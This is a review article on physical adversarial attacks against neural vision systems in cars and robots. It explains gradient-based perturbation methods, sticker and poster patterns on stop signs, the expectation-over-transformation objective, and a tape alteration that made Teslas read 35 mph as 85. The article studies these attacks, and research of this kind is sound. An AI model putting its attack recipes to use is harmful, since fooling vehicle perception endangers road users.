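# Physical adversarial attacks on the vision systems of vehicles and robots

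## Attackers who change pixels and attackers who change objects

Cars with driver assistance, delivery robots and camera drones use neural networks to identify pedestrians, lane lines, stop signs and other parts of a scene from camera images. Engineers call these machines cyber-physical systems because their software reads sensors and controls physical movement. In a physical adversarial attack, someone makes an object, such as a sticker or a patterned umbrella, and places it in the camera's view to cause errors in the network's output. A pixel-level attack tries to cause the same kind of error by changing the image data after the camera has recorded it.

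Pixel-level attacks came first, and researchers worked out most of the field's mathematics on them. For a vehicle on the road, though, physical attacks are the more concrete threat, because the attacker only has to alter an object the camera sees, not the image data inside the vehicle. This advantage has little to do with which attack is stronger against a model, and it comes with drawbacks for the attacker.

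### Changing pixels

In the broad sense, an adversarial example is any input designed to make a machine-learning model err. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) adopt this definition in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* and point out that an input counts because an adversary supplied it, whatever its other properties. Much of the literature uses a narrower sense, in which the attacker starts from an image that the model handles correctly and changes it slightly.

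Let x be the image, a long list of pixel values between 0 and 255, and let f be the model, which gives the correct label y for x. The attacker looks for a change d such that

f(x + d) ≠ y, with |dᵢ| ≤ e at every pixel i.

When e = 8, no pixel value changes by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, about 3% of the range, and a person usually won't notice the difference.

Random noise makes a poor d, even when it is much larger than e. What the attacker needs is the gradient of the model's loss J, a number that grows as the model does worse on the correct label. At each pixel the sign of the gradient gives the direction, brighter or darker, in which the loss rises. The "fast" method moves every pixel by the full allowance in that direction, in a single step:

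d = e · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y)).

Iterative methods take many small steps, recompute the gradient after each one, and clip the result so that no pixel differs from its original value by more than e. They find finer changes and are usually more effective when applied directly to the image file.

All of this takes white-box knowledge, since computing the gradient requires the model's weights. An attacker without the weights can compute d on a surrogate, a different model that does the same job, and hope it transfers to the target. Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2014 that an image computed to fool one network often fools another.

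Researchers still regularly use pixel-level attacks. *Off the Rails* (2026) applies them to driving planners that go from camera images straight to a planned path. It changes each pixel by at most 8/255, and only in the images from one camera, by default the one facing forward. The attack alters the raw image before the planner's software stitches and resizes it. This takes one line of code on a test bench, but an attacker targeting a moving car would first have to get that code into the car.

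### The printed photographs of 2016

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, observed that all earlier work on adversarial examples for neural networks had let the attacker feed data directly into the model. Nobody knew whether adversarial images would still fool a model after being photographed. To test this, they computed adversarial images for Inception v3, a standard image classifier, and printed them next to the clean originals on an office printer. They then photographed the sheets with a Nexus 5x phone, cropped the photographs automatically and gave the crops back to the classifier. Each experiment used 102 images. They did not try to adapt the images to the printer or the camera.

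The table gives the share of images that the classifier labelled correctly with e = 16, the largest change they printed.

| Method | Clean images, photographed | Attacked images, as files | Attacked images, photographed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 79.8% | 36.3% | 36.4% |
| Basic iterative | 72.9% | 28.4% | 49.0% |
| Iterative, towards the least likely class | 71.1% | 1.0% | 60.0% |

Images made with the fast method, the cruder one, lost little of their effect when printed and photographed. The least-likely-class method, the most refined, had reduced the classifier's accuracy on the original files to almost nothing, but its images lost most of their effect. Kurakin and colleagues also computed a "destruction rate", the share of successful adversarial images that the classifier got right again after they were printed and photographed. It was 12.5% for the fast method and 72.2% for the least-likely-class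 method, where it rose above 90% at smaller values of e. They explain that iterative methods rely on precise relationships between pixel values, which printing and photographing disturb.

One variant of the experiment makes this explanation more convincing. The attacker printed only images on which the attack had already worked with high confidence. With the fast method, accuracy on the photographs fell to 5.1%. With the least-likely-class method, it was 87.5%, higher than with images drawn at random.

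The group then tested several of its printouts on a phone demo app with a different classifier, and the app mislabelled them too. This was an early sign that adversarial images could transfer between classifiers even when viewed through a camera, though the group did not test this in detail.

The test is weak evidence about vehicles. The phone pointed roughly straight at the page in ordinary indoor light, and *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, notes that the printouts seemed to work only with small variations in lighting, distance and angle. Kurakin and colleagues called their figures a lower bound and expected an attacker who modelled the camera to do better. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) supports this expectation. It repeated the set-up with six images but computed each change from the classifier's output on the photographed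 print, and accuracy fell to zero in many cases. The same images were poor attacks when given to the classifier as files. An attack has to be designed for the way the image will reach the model, because a pattern computed for one route can be nearly useless on another.

### From a surface to an image

An attacker who works with objects has no d to choose. What the attacker chooses is a surface p, the colours on a sticker or a board, and the rest of the process turns p into an image:

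x = R(p, s),

where s stands for everything else that shapes the picture: distance, angle, light, lens, sensor and the camera's own processing. The attack succeeds on a frame if f(R(p, s)) is wrong. The attacker wants that to hold for most of the values of s that will occur as the machine moves past, with a single p, fixed on the day of printing. The usual answer is to compute p over many simulated viewpoints at once.

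Wei, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision*, divide a physical attack into four steps: computing the pattern, making the object, capturing it with a sensor, and the attack itself. Only the first step happens inside a computer the attacker controls. Each of the other steps can go wrong, and the changes have to be strong enough for a sensor to pick up. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World*, explain that pixel-level changes carry over badly to physical objects because they are faint and spread over the entire image, and a camera does not capture them clearly.

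A pixel-level attacker can alter every pixel, but only slightly. An attacker with an adversarial patch, a printed pattern that covers part of the scene, can alter only the pixels under the patch but can give them any colour a printer can produce. Kurakin and colleagues drew this contrast between their own images and the printed spectacle frames that Sharif and colleagues used to fool face recognition in the same year. People can see strong colours too, and whether a passer-by finds them suspicious depends on the object.

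Some of the circumstances in s disrupt a pattern more than others. When Kurakin and colleagues applied single transformations to their images on the computer, changing brightness or contrast undid fewer than 5% of the fast and basic iterative attacks, while blur, noise and JPEG compression undid up to 80 or 90% of the iterative ones. These attacks made faint changes across a full image, so the results are weak evidence about bold patches, but they suggest that dim light is a smaller problem for an attacker than a blurred or compressed frame.

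The camera's processing affects whether an attack works. *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (2021) describes images that fool a classifier behind one make of camera pipeline but not the same classifier behind others. An attacker might therefore need to know about the camera as well as the model's weights, and an attack on one car may fail on another that has the same network but a different camera.

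Projected-light attacks cast an image onto a surface, and laser spoofing creates false readings in a sensor. Both differ from attacks that use a specially made object.

### Goal, knowledge, access, means

A success rate is hard to interpret unless the reader knows what the attacker was allowed to do, so security researchers write down a threat model. According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a threat model normally covers the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and a claim about a defence is often unfalsifiable without one. For machines that move, it helps to divide capabilities into access (what the attacker can reach) and means (what the attacker can do there).

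| | Pixel-level attacker | Physical attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A wrong output for a given image, either any error or a chosen one | A wrong movement, such as a missed stop, a drift out of the lane or a needless halt |
| Knowledge | Usually the weights of the model | Usually the weights of the model or of a surrogate, and little about the rest of the vehicle |
| Access | Write access to the image data between camera and model | A place in the camera's view |
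| Means | A change of at most e at every pixel, fresh for each frame if need be | One fixed surface of limited size, in any printable colours |

The entries describe typical cases. A physical attacker may accept any error, and many papers on physical attacks measure only the model's output.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns against comparing success rates across threat models, and a recent result illustrates the problem. *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) tests driving models that take images and text together and answer in text. It reports an average success rate of 54% for an adversarial texture on a vehicle and 7% for a pixel-level attack. Much of this gap comes from what each attack was allowed to change. The pixel-level changes had to stay within a small limit and were spread over the whole image, many of them in regions that get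 little attention from such models, while the texture was on a vehicle. The case for taking physical attacks more seriously therefore has to rest on something other than a comparison of success rates.

### What each attacker has to reach

The two kinds of attacker differ in the access they need. To change the pixels seen by a moving car, an attacker must be able to alter data inside the car, because the image exists as data only there, on its way from the camera to the model. *Attacking Deep Learning AI Hardware with Universal Adversarial Perturbation* (2021) describes one way to do this, in which malware or a Trojan (a hidden malicious function in the hardware or software) places adversarial noise next to the image in the memory of the chip that runs the network. *Signing Right Away* (2025) describes another, in which a malicious component in a phone or professional camera intercepts data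 on the link between the image sensor and the processor. A particular car may or may not leave that link equally open, but the attacker would presumably also need time alone with the vehicle.

An attacker who can adjust a camera's pixels by eight steps out of 255 could also replace the whole video. The component in *Signing Right Away* feeds in an entirely fabricated video, which the host accepts as its own camera's output. Malware in the driving software may be able to do even more. *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a review of 53 papers on the security of AI in autonomous driving, describes attacks that compromise one program in the driving system and alter the messages that components send to each other. An intruder in such a system could perhaps command the brakes directly, though a production car may have barriers between its camera software and its brakes.

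Gilmer and colleagues argue more generally that if an attacker can reach the goal more easily without a labelling error, studying adversarial examples may miss something important about the system's security. An intruder who can replace the whole image has little reason to make an imperceptible change.

An intruder who has already broken into the system might still have a good reason to make subtle pixel-level changes, so that recorded images look normal afterwards and monitoring software raises no alarm. *Attacking Deep Learning AI Hardware* claims this sort of stealth for its method, and it could be valuable to someone who meant to attack repeatedly. In that case, the pixel-level attack is a way to conceal the break-in, which was the hard part.

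An attacker who puts a sticker on a sign or a board by the road needs no access to the vehicle, its software or its maker's network. The object only has to be in the camera's view. In *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2024) sort 21 papers by whether the attack needs such access. "Outside" attackers change the environment or interfere with sensors. "Inside" attackers change the model's input while it runs, for instance with malware, or tamper with its training data. The paper ranks outside attacks as the easiest to mount.

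A physical object also stays in place, so it can affect every passing vehicle that runs the same model, whereas tampering with a cable affects only one car. *Physical AI* also lists compromised software updates among the routes open to attackers, and a malicious update would reach a whole fleet at once, which is more cars than would pass one street corner. The roadside attacker reaches fewer vehicles than that, but with very little effort.

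Counts of published work show the same pattern. In the review by Shen and colleagues, 63.0% of attacks alter the physical environment, 27.8% target sensors and 11.1% require access to the vehicle's computers. These figures deserve less weight than they may seem to, because the reviewers left out work that assumed changes to digital images without showing how anyone could make them in a car. The figures also reflect what researchers find worth studying, which may differ from what an attacker would choose.

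### What the physical attacker gives up

An attacker who changes pixels sees the exact frame and can compute a change for it. An attacker who changes objects must choose one pattern in advance and cannot control the camera's viewpoint, the lighting, or when a vehicle passes. A lorry may also block the camera's view of the pattern. Because the attack works on whoever passes, it is poorly suited to harming one particular person.

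People who judge these attacks by the access they require tend to overlook the bigger difficulty, which is knowledge of the model. Of the attacks that Shen and colleagues reviewed, 66.7% assume white-box knowledge and only 9.3% assume no knowledge of the internals. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues find the same pattern, with only four of their 21 papers describing attacks that don't require knowledge of the model's internals. They conclude that although changing the environment may look easy, most of these attacks are unrealistic unless the model leaks or the attacker's surrogate closely resembles it. The attacker doesn't need to break into the vehicle's systems on the day of the attack, but someone may first have had to obtain the model or a close likeness of it.

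Even so, an attacker who changes objects is better placed than one who changes pixels. The physical attacker can work from a leaked model, or buy a car of the same type and study it, and then copy the resulting pattern as often as needed. An attacker who changes pixels must gain write access to each vehicle separately, unless they control the updates. Some physical attackers may not need a computed pattern at all, which raises a doubt about the entire field. But the strength of any single result depends heavily on how much the attacker knew, so readers should check that first when they see a headline success rate.

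### What pixel-level research is for

Pixel-level work is still useful for physical attacks. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) states that changing a model's input directly is difficult in the real world, but that digital attacks are the basis for physical ones. An attacker can use the same loss, gradient and step in the direction of the gradient's sign for p as for d, provided they can also compute how p appears in the image. Shen and colleagues found in their review that surface texture was the most common means of attack, used in half of all cases, and suggest that this is because it is the most direct adaptation of pixel-level changes.

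Pixel-level tests also measure how badly a model can do on images very close to ones it handles well. Physical tests cannot measure this because their results also depend on the camera, the weather and the printer. A printed sign may fail to fool a detector because the detector is robust or because the print is poor, but a search over pixels that succeeds with a tiny e shows that the model is fragile at that point.

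The "worst case" here is the worst only among images within e of the original at every pixel. A sticker on a sign changes a small group of pixels by far more than e, so the search doesn't cover it. A model could resist every change of up to eight steps per pixel and still fail on an image containing a bold patch, or resist the patch and fail under the smaller changes. Engineers who want assurance against physical objects therefore have to search the set of images that those objects can produce.

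### From a wrong label to a wrong movement

Shen and colleagues identify two gaps that a physical attack on a vehicle must cross. The first is between the scene and the model's input, which the surface-to-image function R describes. The second is between the model's error and the vehicle's behaviour.

In most driving systems, the camera sends images to a detector, which marks the objects in each frame. A tracker links detections of the same object across frames and estimates its position and speed. A planner uses this information, along with predictions of where other road users will go, to choose a path and speed. A controller turns the plan into steering, throttle and braking. Some systems replace part or all of this chain with a single end-to-end network that maps images to steering, so there may be no separate tracker to filter out errors.

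When the vehicle moves, its camera records the scene from a new position and the chain starts again. Engineers call this a closed loop. An error in a car can therefore affect the images that follow, whereas a mistake on one image in a test set has no effect on the next. If a steering error turns the car slightly, the camera takes the next image from the wrong position, and the next decision is based on that image. The loop can also repair errors. If a car misses a distant stop sign and drives on, the sign grows in the image, and the detector finds it with plenty of room to brake.

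Only 25.4% of the papers that Shen and colleagues reviewed included an evaluation at the level of the whole vehicle. For camera-based object detection, the most studied target, the share was 7.4%.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, measured how much the omission mattered. They took published attacks that hide stop signs from detectors, printed the signs, and filmed them by a real road from 45 metres down to 4. For each stretch of road, they measured how often the detector found the sign. They then ran a simulated car with a tracker, planner and controller at 25 to 35 miles per hour, deleting detections at random to match the measured rates. The most effective attack had a model-level success rate of 71.2%, but none of the attacks made the car run the stop line.

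The tracker explains much of this. It keeps an object in memory and drops it only after the detector has missed it in a set number of consecutive frames. At 30 miles per hour, the simulated car needed about 15 metres to brake. Under one of the attacks, the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres. If misses are independent and the tracker drops an object after six in a row, one of the study's settings, the chance of losing the sign over any given six frames is 0.096⁶, or less than one in a million. With a miss rate of 98%, the chance is about 89%. A modest fall in the detection rate therefore has almost no effect on the car's behaviour. An attack has to hide the sign in nearly every frame around the distance where braking must begin to make the tracker drop it reliably.

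The 71.2% figure also overstates the attack's effect. It is an average over nine distance bands, and in the five bands beyond 20 metres, YOLO v2, the older detector used in the test, never detected the clean sign either. By the same measure, a clean stop sign would have a "success rate" of about 66%. In the two bands between 5 and 15 metres, where the detector mostly or always found the clean sign, the attack hid the sign in 10.0% and 23.8% of frames.

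Violations rose from zero to about 70% on average when Wang and colleagues recomputed the patterns to account for the vehicle, concentrating on the distances at which losing the sign still affects whether the car can stop. They also tested a printed T-shirt pattern that hides pedestrians. The original attack already led to collisions in about 47% of runs, and the redesigned one in about 82%. The gap between model-level and system-level success is real, but it varies with the target, and an attacker who knows about it can close much of it.

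The simulation deleted detections independently from frame to frame, but successive frames on a real road look alike, so a detector that misses a sign once will probably miss it again in the next frame. Runs of misses make a tracker lose the sign. The zero result may therefore make the car look safer than it is, and a simulator that works from average detection rates cannot measure by how much. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites the study as a reason to run attacks in a closed loop on physical hardware, where the camera and the motion are both real.

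## Stickers on a stop sign

The best-known physical adversarial attack is a stop sign with a few black and white stickers on it. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, computed the stickers so that a neural network trained on road signs would classify the sign as "Speed Limit 45", while a person would see a defaced stop sign. Earlier researchers had photographed sheets of paper or worn printed spectacle frames in front of a camera. This group filmed a full-size road sign from a moving car, and their pictures made the threat widely known.

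The attacker can alter the sign but nothing in the car, and knows the classifier's weights. Eykholt and colleagues argue that an attacker could closely approximate the model by reverse-engineering a vehicle, and they leave attacks without the weights as an open question. They disguised the attack as graffiti because people are used to vandalised signs and ignore them.

### What the search minimises

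The group's algorithm looks for the pattern d that makes this sum as small as possible:

λ‖M·d‖ + N(M·d) + averageᵢ J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·d)), y*).

Here y* is the label the attacker wants, and J is a loss that shrinks as the model f comes closer to giving that label.

M is the mask, a grid the size of the image with ones where a sticker may go and zeros everywhere else. Multiplying d by M removes every change outside the stickers. Without the mask, the search would also alter the trees behind the sign, which an attacker can't change and which look different from each position on the road. The mask also sets the outline of the stickers, so the group could shape them like graffiti.

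The term ‖M·d‖ measures how much the stickers change the sign's colours, and λ sets the weight of this term. A larger λ produces a fainter pattern. The group raised λ for a test on a right-turn sign, where they wanted only a subtle change to the arrow. The classifier gave the target label in 11 of 15 photographs.

N is a penalty for colours that a printer cannot make, which the group took from the earlier work on spectacle frames. For each colour in the pattern, the computer measures the distance to every colour on a list of printable colours and multiplies these distances together. N is the sum of these products. A colour on the list adds nothing to N, because one of its distances is zero, while a colour far from everything on the list adds a large amount.

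The last term accounts for the moving camera. The xᵢ are photographs of a real sign taken from many distances and angles and in different light, along with copies that the group cropped, brightened or distorted by computer. Tᵢ fits the pattern to each photograph, so if the sign is tilted in the picture, the stickers tilt with it. The average loss stays high if a pattern works from only one spot.

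### Expectation over transformation

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, gave the same idea a more general form, which they called expectation over transformation. Let x be the original surface, x′ the attacker's version, and t a random transformation, such as a rotation or a change of light, drawn from a distribution T that the attacker chooses. The attacker looks for the x′ that maximises

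E over t from T of [ log P(y* | t(x′)) − λ · distance(t(x′), t(x)) ].

The first term rewards a high probability for the target label, and the second keeps the object looking like the original. The optimizer can't compute the average over transformations exactly, so at each step it samples a batch of them, computes the gradient for each, and moves x′ in the average direction. For a solid object, t is the whole rendering process. Once the pose is fixed, each pixel is a weighted sum of points on the painted surface plus a constant, so the gradient is easy to compute.

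The group used this method to 3D-print a turtle designed to be classified as a rifle, a label they had picked at random. They tested it on Inception v3, the classifier used in the 2016 experiments with printed photographs. In 100 photographs taken from many sides, Inception v3 labelled the turtle a rifle 82 times, gave it another wrong label 16 times and labelled it correctly twice. It labelled a baseball designed to be classified as an espresso as one in 59 photographs, and correctly in 10. It labelled ordinary prints of both objects correctly.

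Colours varied from one 3D print to the next, so a fixed list of printable colours would not have helped much. Athalye and colleagues instead added random colour errors to T and searched for a pattern that worked despite them.

Making a pattern work under a wider range of transformations usually requires changing the surface more, and the method doesn't guarantee that the pattern will work outside that range. For the turtle, T included every rotation and large changes in brightness, but the simulated camera distance varied only from 2.5 to 3 units, a factor of 1.2. A sign grows tenfold in the image as a car approaches from 40 metres to 4. So although the turtle is good evidence that a pattern can work from all sides, it is weak evidence that one can work over a car's range of distances.

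The two groups disagreed about where the views should come from. Eykholt and colleagues thought that simulated transformations alone would miss subtle physical effects, so they photographed real signs. Athalye's group replied that taking and preparing many photographs of each object is laborious, and that it is unclear how to extend the approach to solid shapes. Simulation was more practical, and Eykholt's group relied on it more heavily when they moved on to harder targets.

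### Why the pattern has to be coarse

The width of an object in an image, in pixels, is the camera's focal length in pixels times the object's real width, divided by its distance. For a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a sign 0.75 metres wide:

- at 30 metres, the sign spans 1,000 × 0.75 / 30 = 25 pixels;
- at 10 metres, it spans 1,000 × 0.75 / 10 = 75 pixels.

Suppose an attacker prints a fine pattern of 300 by 300 cells on the sign, each 2.5 millimetres wide. One camera pixel covers 4 by 4 cells at 10 metres and 12 by 12 at 30 metres. At 30 metres, each pixel records roughly the average of 144 cells. If half of them are brighter than the sign and half are darker, the average is close to the sign's own colour and the pattern disappears from the image. A patch of one colour 10 centimetres wide is still 10 pixels across at 10 metres and about 3 at 30 metres, so the camera picks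 it up at both distances.

This is why physical attacks on signs use bold shapes. These shapes are hard to conceal because, as Wei and colleagues point out, traffic signs look so plain and uniform that any change large enough for a camera to capture is very noticeable. Attackers who disguise the change as graffiti accept that people will see it and rely on them to assume it has an innocent explanation.

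### In the laboratory and from a moving car

Eykholt and colleagues trained both of their target classifiers themselves. LISA-CNN is a small network that sorts American signs into 17 types, with 91% accuracy on its test images. They trained GTSRB-CNN on German signs, replacing the German stop signs with American ones, and it reached 95.7% accuracy.

For the stationary tests, the group photographed each sign from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet away (1.5 to 12 metres), including some well off to the side. For the drive-by tests, they fixed a phone to a car, started filming about 250 feet (76 metres) from the sign and drove past it on a straight track at up to 20 miles per hour. The classifier labelled every tenth frame. The group counted an attack as successful only if the classifier labelled the altered sign as the speed limit they had chosen and had read a clean sign correctly from the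 same place.

| Object | Classifier | Stationary | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster over the whole sign | LISA-CNN | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers that look like graffiti lettering | LISA-CNN | 66.7% | no figure |
| Stickers that look like abstract art | LISA-CNN | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stickers that look like abstract art | GTSRB-CNN | 80% | 87.5% |

The stationary percentages come from only 15 photographs each, and some of the successes were narrow. When the sign with abstract stickers was photographed from 15 feet straight ahead, LISA-CNN gave "Speed Limit 45" a probability of 0.79 and "Stop" 0.05. From 5 feet and 45 degrees to the side, the probabilities were 0.37 and 0.31. The method also worked on objects other than signs. With a single sticker on a microwave oven, Inception v3 classified it as a phone in nine out of ten photographs.

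A bigger weakness is that a person cropped every image to the sign before the classifier received it. When the group tried random crops that contained most of the sign, the abstract stickers produced the chosen speed limit about 70% of the time on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN. The classifiers still gave some wrong label in 90% and 100% of cases respectively, which could be just as dangerous at a junction. But a car has to find the sign without a person's help, and the dispute that followed centred on this difference.

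### The objection from Illinois

The most persistent critics were a group at the University of Illinois. Their first paper, *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, July 2017), tested the older kind of pattern, computed for a single view. They printed attacked stop signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, to simulate full-size signs several metres from a car. They then ran YOLO, a fast and popular object detector, on the photographs. At 0.5 metres, it detected 65% of the clean signs and 29% of those with a pattern from the iterative method. At 1.5 metres, it detected 28% and 27%, so the attack no longer worked.

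The group also fixed printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. YOLO rarely misclassified them, though in one run it labelled a sign as a sports ball for two frames. Lu and colleagues concluded that a car would misclassify such a sign only over a small range of distances, and that a simple majority vote over successive frames would correct the error.

This is weak evidence about attacks in general. There was no reason to expect a pattern computed for one view to work from others, and at 1.5 metres the detector missed 72% of clean signs, which left little room for an attack to make detection worse. One result also counts against the group's conclusion. The patterns computed against a classifier were coarser, and those made with the fast method worked better from further away. At 1.5 metres, 7% of signs with these patterns were recognised, compared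 with 30% of clean ones. The July paper did well to ask whether anyone could make a pattern that works from most viewpoints. The group wrote that if nobody could, adversarial examples might turn out to be a curiosity.

In October, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) tested the sticker attack in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. They ran two standard detectors, YOLO and the slower but more accurate Faster R-CNN, on the photographs and videos that Eykholt's group had made. Both detectors found the stop sign in all of the published photographs. In the videos, they detected the attacked signs about as well as ordinary ones.

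A classifier names the main object in an image, while a detector finds the objects in a whole scene, draws a box around each and labels it. A car needs a detector because its camera captures whole scenes rather than cropped pictures of signs. Detectors place their boxes imprecisely, so the sign's position in the box varies, and they use the surroundings as well as the sign. Lu and colleagues argued that these two properties make an adversarial pattern harder to construct.

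They also suspected that the cropping had removed the effect of distance, which the tests were supposed to vary. The classifiers took images of 32 by 32 pixels. With the camera in the example above, a stop sign is 32 pixels wide at about 23 metres. At shorter distances, cropping the image to the sign and shrinking it to 32 by 32 gives almost the same picture whether the sign was 5 metres away or 20. If that is how the group cropped their images, success at many distances was much weaker evidence than it seemed. The objection is strong, and the drop in targeted success with looser crops fits it. The critics claimed only that nobody had yet shown a physical object that could fool a detector, not that detectors were immune.

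### Stickers against detectors

That changed within two months, partly through the critics' own work. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) computed patterns from videos of a camera approaching real stop signs. The patterns fooled Faster R-CNN, but only with very large changes to the sign. They printed three designs, two of which made little difference on the road. With the third and most extreme, the detector found the attacked sign in 37% of frames and a real sign nearby in 74%. The real sign was the smaller of the two, so the comparison may understate the effect. Patterns that covered only a small part of the sign mostly failed, even when tested digitally. Lu and colleagues took this as a hint that drawing boxes around objects is a natural defence.

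In the same month, *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (Eykholt, Evtimov et al., 2017) reported a stickered sign that YOLO detected only when the camera was close, probably too late for a car to brake safely. The full account, *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov et al., 2018), kept the structure of the earlier method but changed three parts of it.

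They needed a new loss because they now wanted the sign to go undetected (a hiding attack). YOLO v2, the version they attacked, divides the image into a 19 by 19 grid and proposes five boxes per cell, 1,805 in total. One confident box is enough for a detection, so the loss is the highest stop-sign probability in any box, and the search has to push it below the detector's threshold.

In early trials, the patterns failed when the sign moved to another part of the image. To address this, the group placed and rotated the sign at random in the scene throughout the search, which is expectation over transformation with simulated views.

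They also penalised total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels, instead of the size of the change. A pattern with large areas of even colour has a low total variation. The old penalty had produced speckled patterns that lost their effect as the camera moved away, much as expected from the arithmetic of pixels and cells.

The group filmed each attacked sign in a laboratory and outdoors, starting 30 feet (9 metres) away and continuing until the sign left the picture. The table gives the share of frames in which the detector did not find a stop sign. The group computed the patterns against YOLO v2 only, so the figures for Faster R-CNN measure how well the patterns transfer to another detector.

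| | YOLO v2, indoors | YOLO v2, outdoors | Faster R-CNN, indoors | Faster R-CNN, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster | 85.6% | 72.5% | 85.9% | 40.2% |
| Stickers | 85.0% | 63.5% | 58.9% | 18.9% |

This counters the claim that no physical object could fool a detector, and the result has since been reproduced. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the sticker attack and achieved a 60.5% success rate, compared with 63.5% for the original. They then tried such stickers on production cars. *ShapeShifter*, an attack from the same year as the original, succeeded against Faster R-CNN directly.

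The critics were still right about a good deal. The stickers from 2017 did not fool detectors, and the patterns that did were conspicuous. *ShapeShifter* (2018) describes its changes as overt and says a person would probably notice them but still recognize the sign. The attacks also transferred poorly between models outdoors, where it mattered most. Faster R-CNN detected the stickered sign there in about four frames out of five, so an attacker who had guessed wrong about the model would have achieved little. The rates in the table also count every frame without a detection, and Eykholt and colleagues do not compare them with the rate for a clean sign on the same approach, so some of the misses may have had other causes.

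The same paper includes an early appearing attack, which makes a detector report an object that isn't there. The researchers put several copies of a printed sticker on a cupboard and an office wall, and YOLO v2 reported stop signs in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video. The camera was within 10 feet of the stickers, and the researchers call these results preliminary.

### No car in the loop

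These early experiments used small classifiers that the researchers had trained for the purpose and public research detectors from 2015 and 2016. None of them tested the software of a production car, and no vehicle acted on the models' output. A person drove, and the researchers analysed the video for errors, usually afterwards. Eykholt and colleagues acknowledge that they attacked the detector in isolation and that the effect on a full control system was an open question.

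One missing part was a tracker. Both sides in the dispute assumed that a car would take something like a majority vote across frames, which would lose a sign that goes undetected in 63.5% of them. If the misses were independent, a tracker that drops a sign after six misses in a row would have a 0.635⁶, or about 7%, chance of losing it over any given six frames. The published rates don't show how much the misses clustered together.

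The detector tests also left out braking. All of the videos start 9 metres from the sign, but the simulated car that Wang, Luo and colleagues later used to test such attacks needed about 15 metres to stop from 30 miles per hour. At that speed, the car would have had to detect the sign and begin braking before the first frame, so the videos can't show whether it would have stopped. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so from 20 miles per hour the same car would need a little under 7 metres. The outdoor result is therefore informative about slow traffic near a junction, provided that the car had not already detected the sign from further back. The drive-by tests of 2017 started much further away, but they used hand-cropped images and gave a single success rate for the whole approach, with no separate figure for the distance at which a driver or a computer has to decide to brake.

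## Sign recognition in cars on sale

Many cars on sale use a camera to read speed-limit signs, stop signs or both, and display them on the dashboard. In some cars, cruise control also uses the detected speed limit. Carmakers don't publish their sign-recognition models, so researchers testing them have to compute adversarial patterns on a surrogate model or try different objects until one fools the system.

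### Tape on a speed-limit sign

*Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), from the security company McAfee, describes 18 months of research that ended with an early test on two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X. Both cars read signs with the EyeQ3 camera system from Mobileye, which supplies many car makers.

The researchers first reproduced the published stop-sign attacks on their own webcam classifier. They then put similar stickers on a 35 mph sign, which the Teslas read as 85. They removed stickers to find out how many the attack needed, and a single short strip of black tape was enough, whereas the webcam classifier had needed four stickers in particular places.

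The attack worked with tape that altered the shape of a digit, so a computed pattern was unnecessary. Finding the alteration required only a car for testing, with no gradient or knowledge of Mobileye's model.

The error affected the car's speed because a feature set the cruise control to the limit the camera had read. With the altered sign in view, the car began to accelerate towards 85 mph, and the driver braked well before it reached that speed. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* reported that both cars sped up by the full 50 mph, which is more than McAfee claims. *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1* (Beene, 2020) reported that the trick worked only when the driver turned on the assistance function in a certain sequence.

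McAfee informed Tesla and Mobileye of its findings in the autumn of 2019. Tesla acknowledged them and, according to MIT Technology Review, said it would not fix the problem in that generation of hardware. Mobileye replied that the altered sign could fool a person too, and that it had designed the camera to assist a driver. It said autonomous vehicles would check the camera's readings against other data, such as maps.

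Mobileye's first point has some merit, because a 3 with an extra stroke looks a little like an 8. But a driver who misread the digit would still know that 85 is an absurd limit on most roads, and the cruise control did not check for this. The second point is stronger, because a car could catch the error by comparing the camera's reading with a map that has the correct limit.

The test is poor evidence about cars on sale today. The altered sign had no effect on a 2020 car with Mobileye's newest camera, though McAfee calls its testing of that car very limited. Steve Povolny, who led the company's threat research, told Beene that attackers were unlikely to use the method before cars became truly autonomous. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at Duke University, was more worried, because an attacker needs access only to the car's surroundings. The test does show every step from an altered sign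 to a wrong movement in a production car, which the stop-sign experiments of 2017 and 2018 did not.

### Six patterns against four cars

Later tests on production cars covered one model at a time, sometimes an unnamed one, but Wang and colleagues, whose rebuilt sticker attack appeared in the previous section, tried published attacks on four models from 2023 and 2024, all from leading brands in the United States. Their slides show five models and state that the group tested four of them, so that readers can't tell which car did badly. The group also informed the companies concerned.

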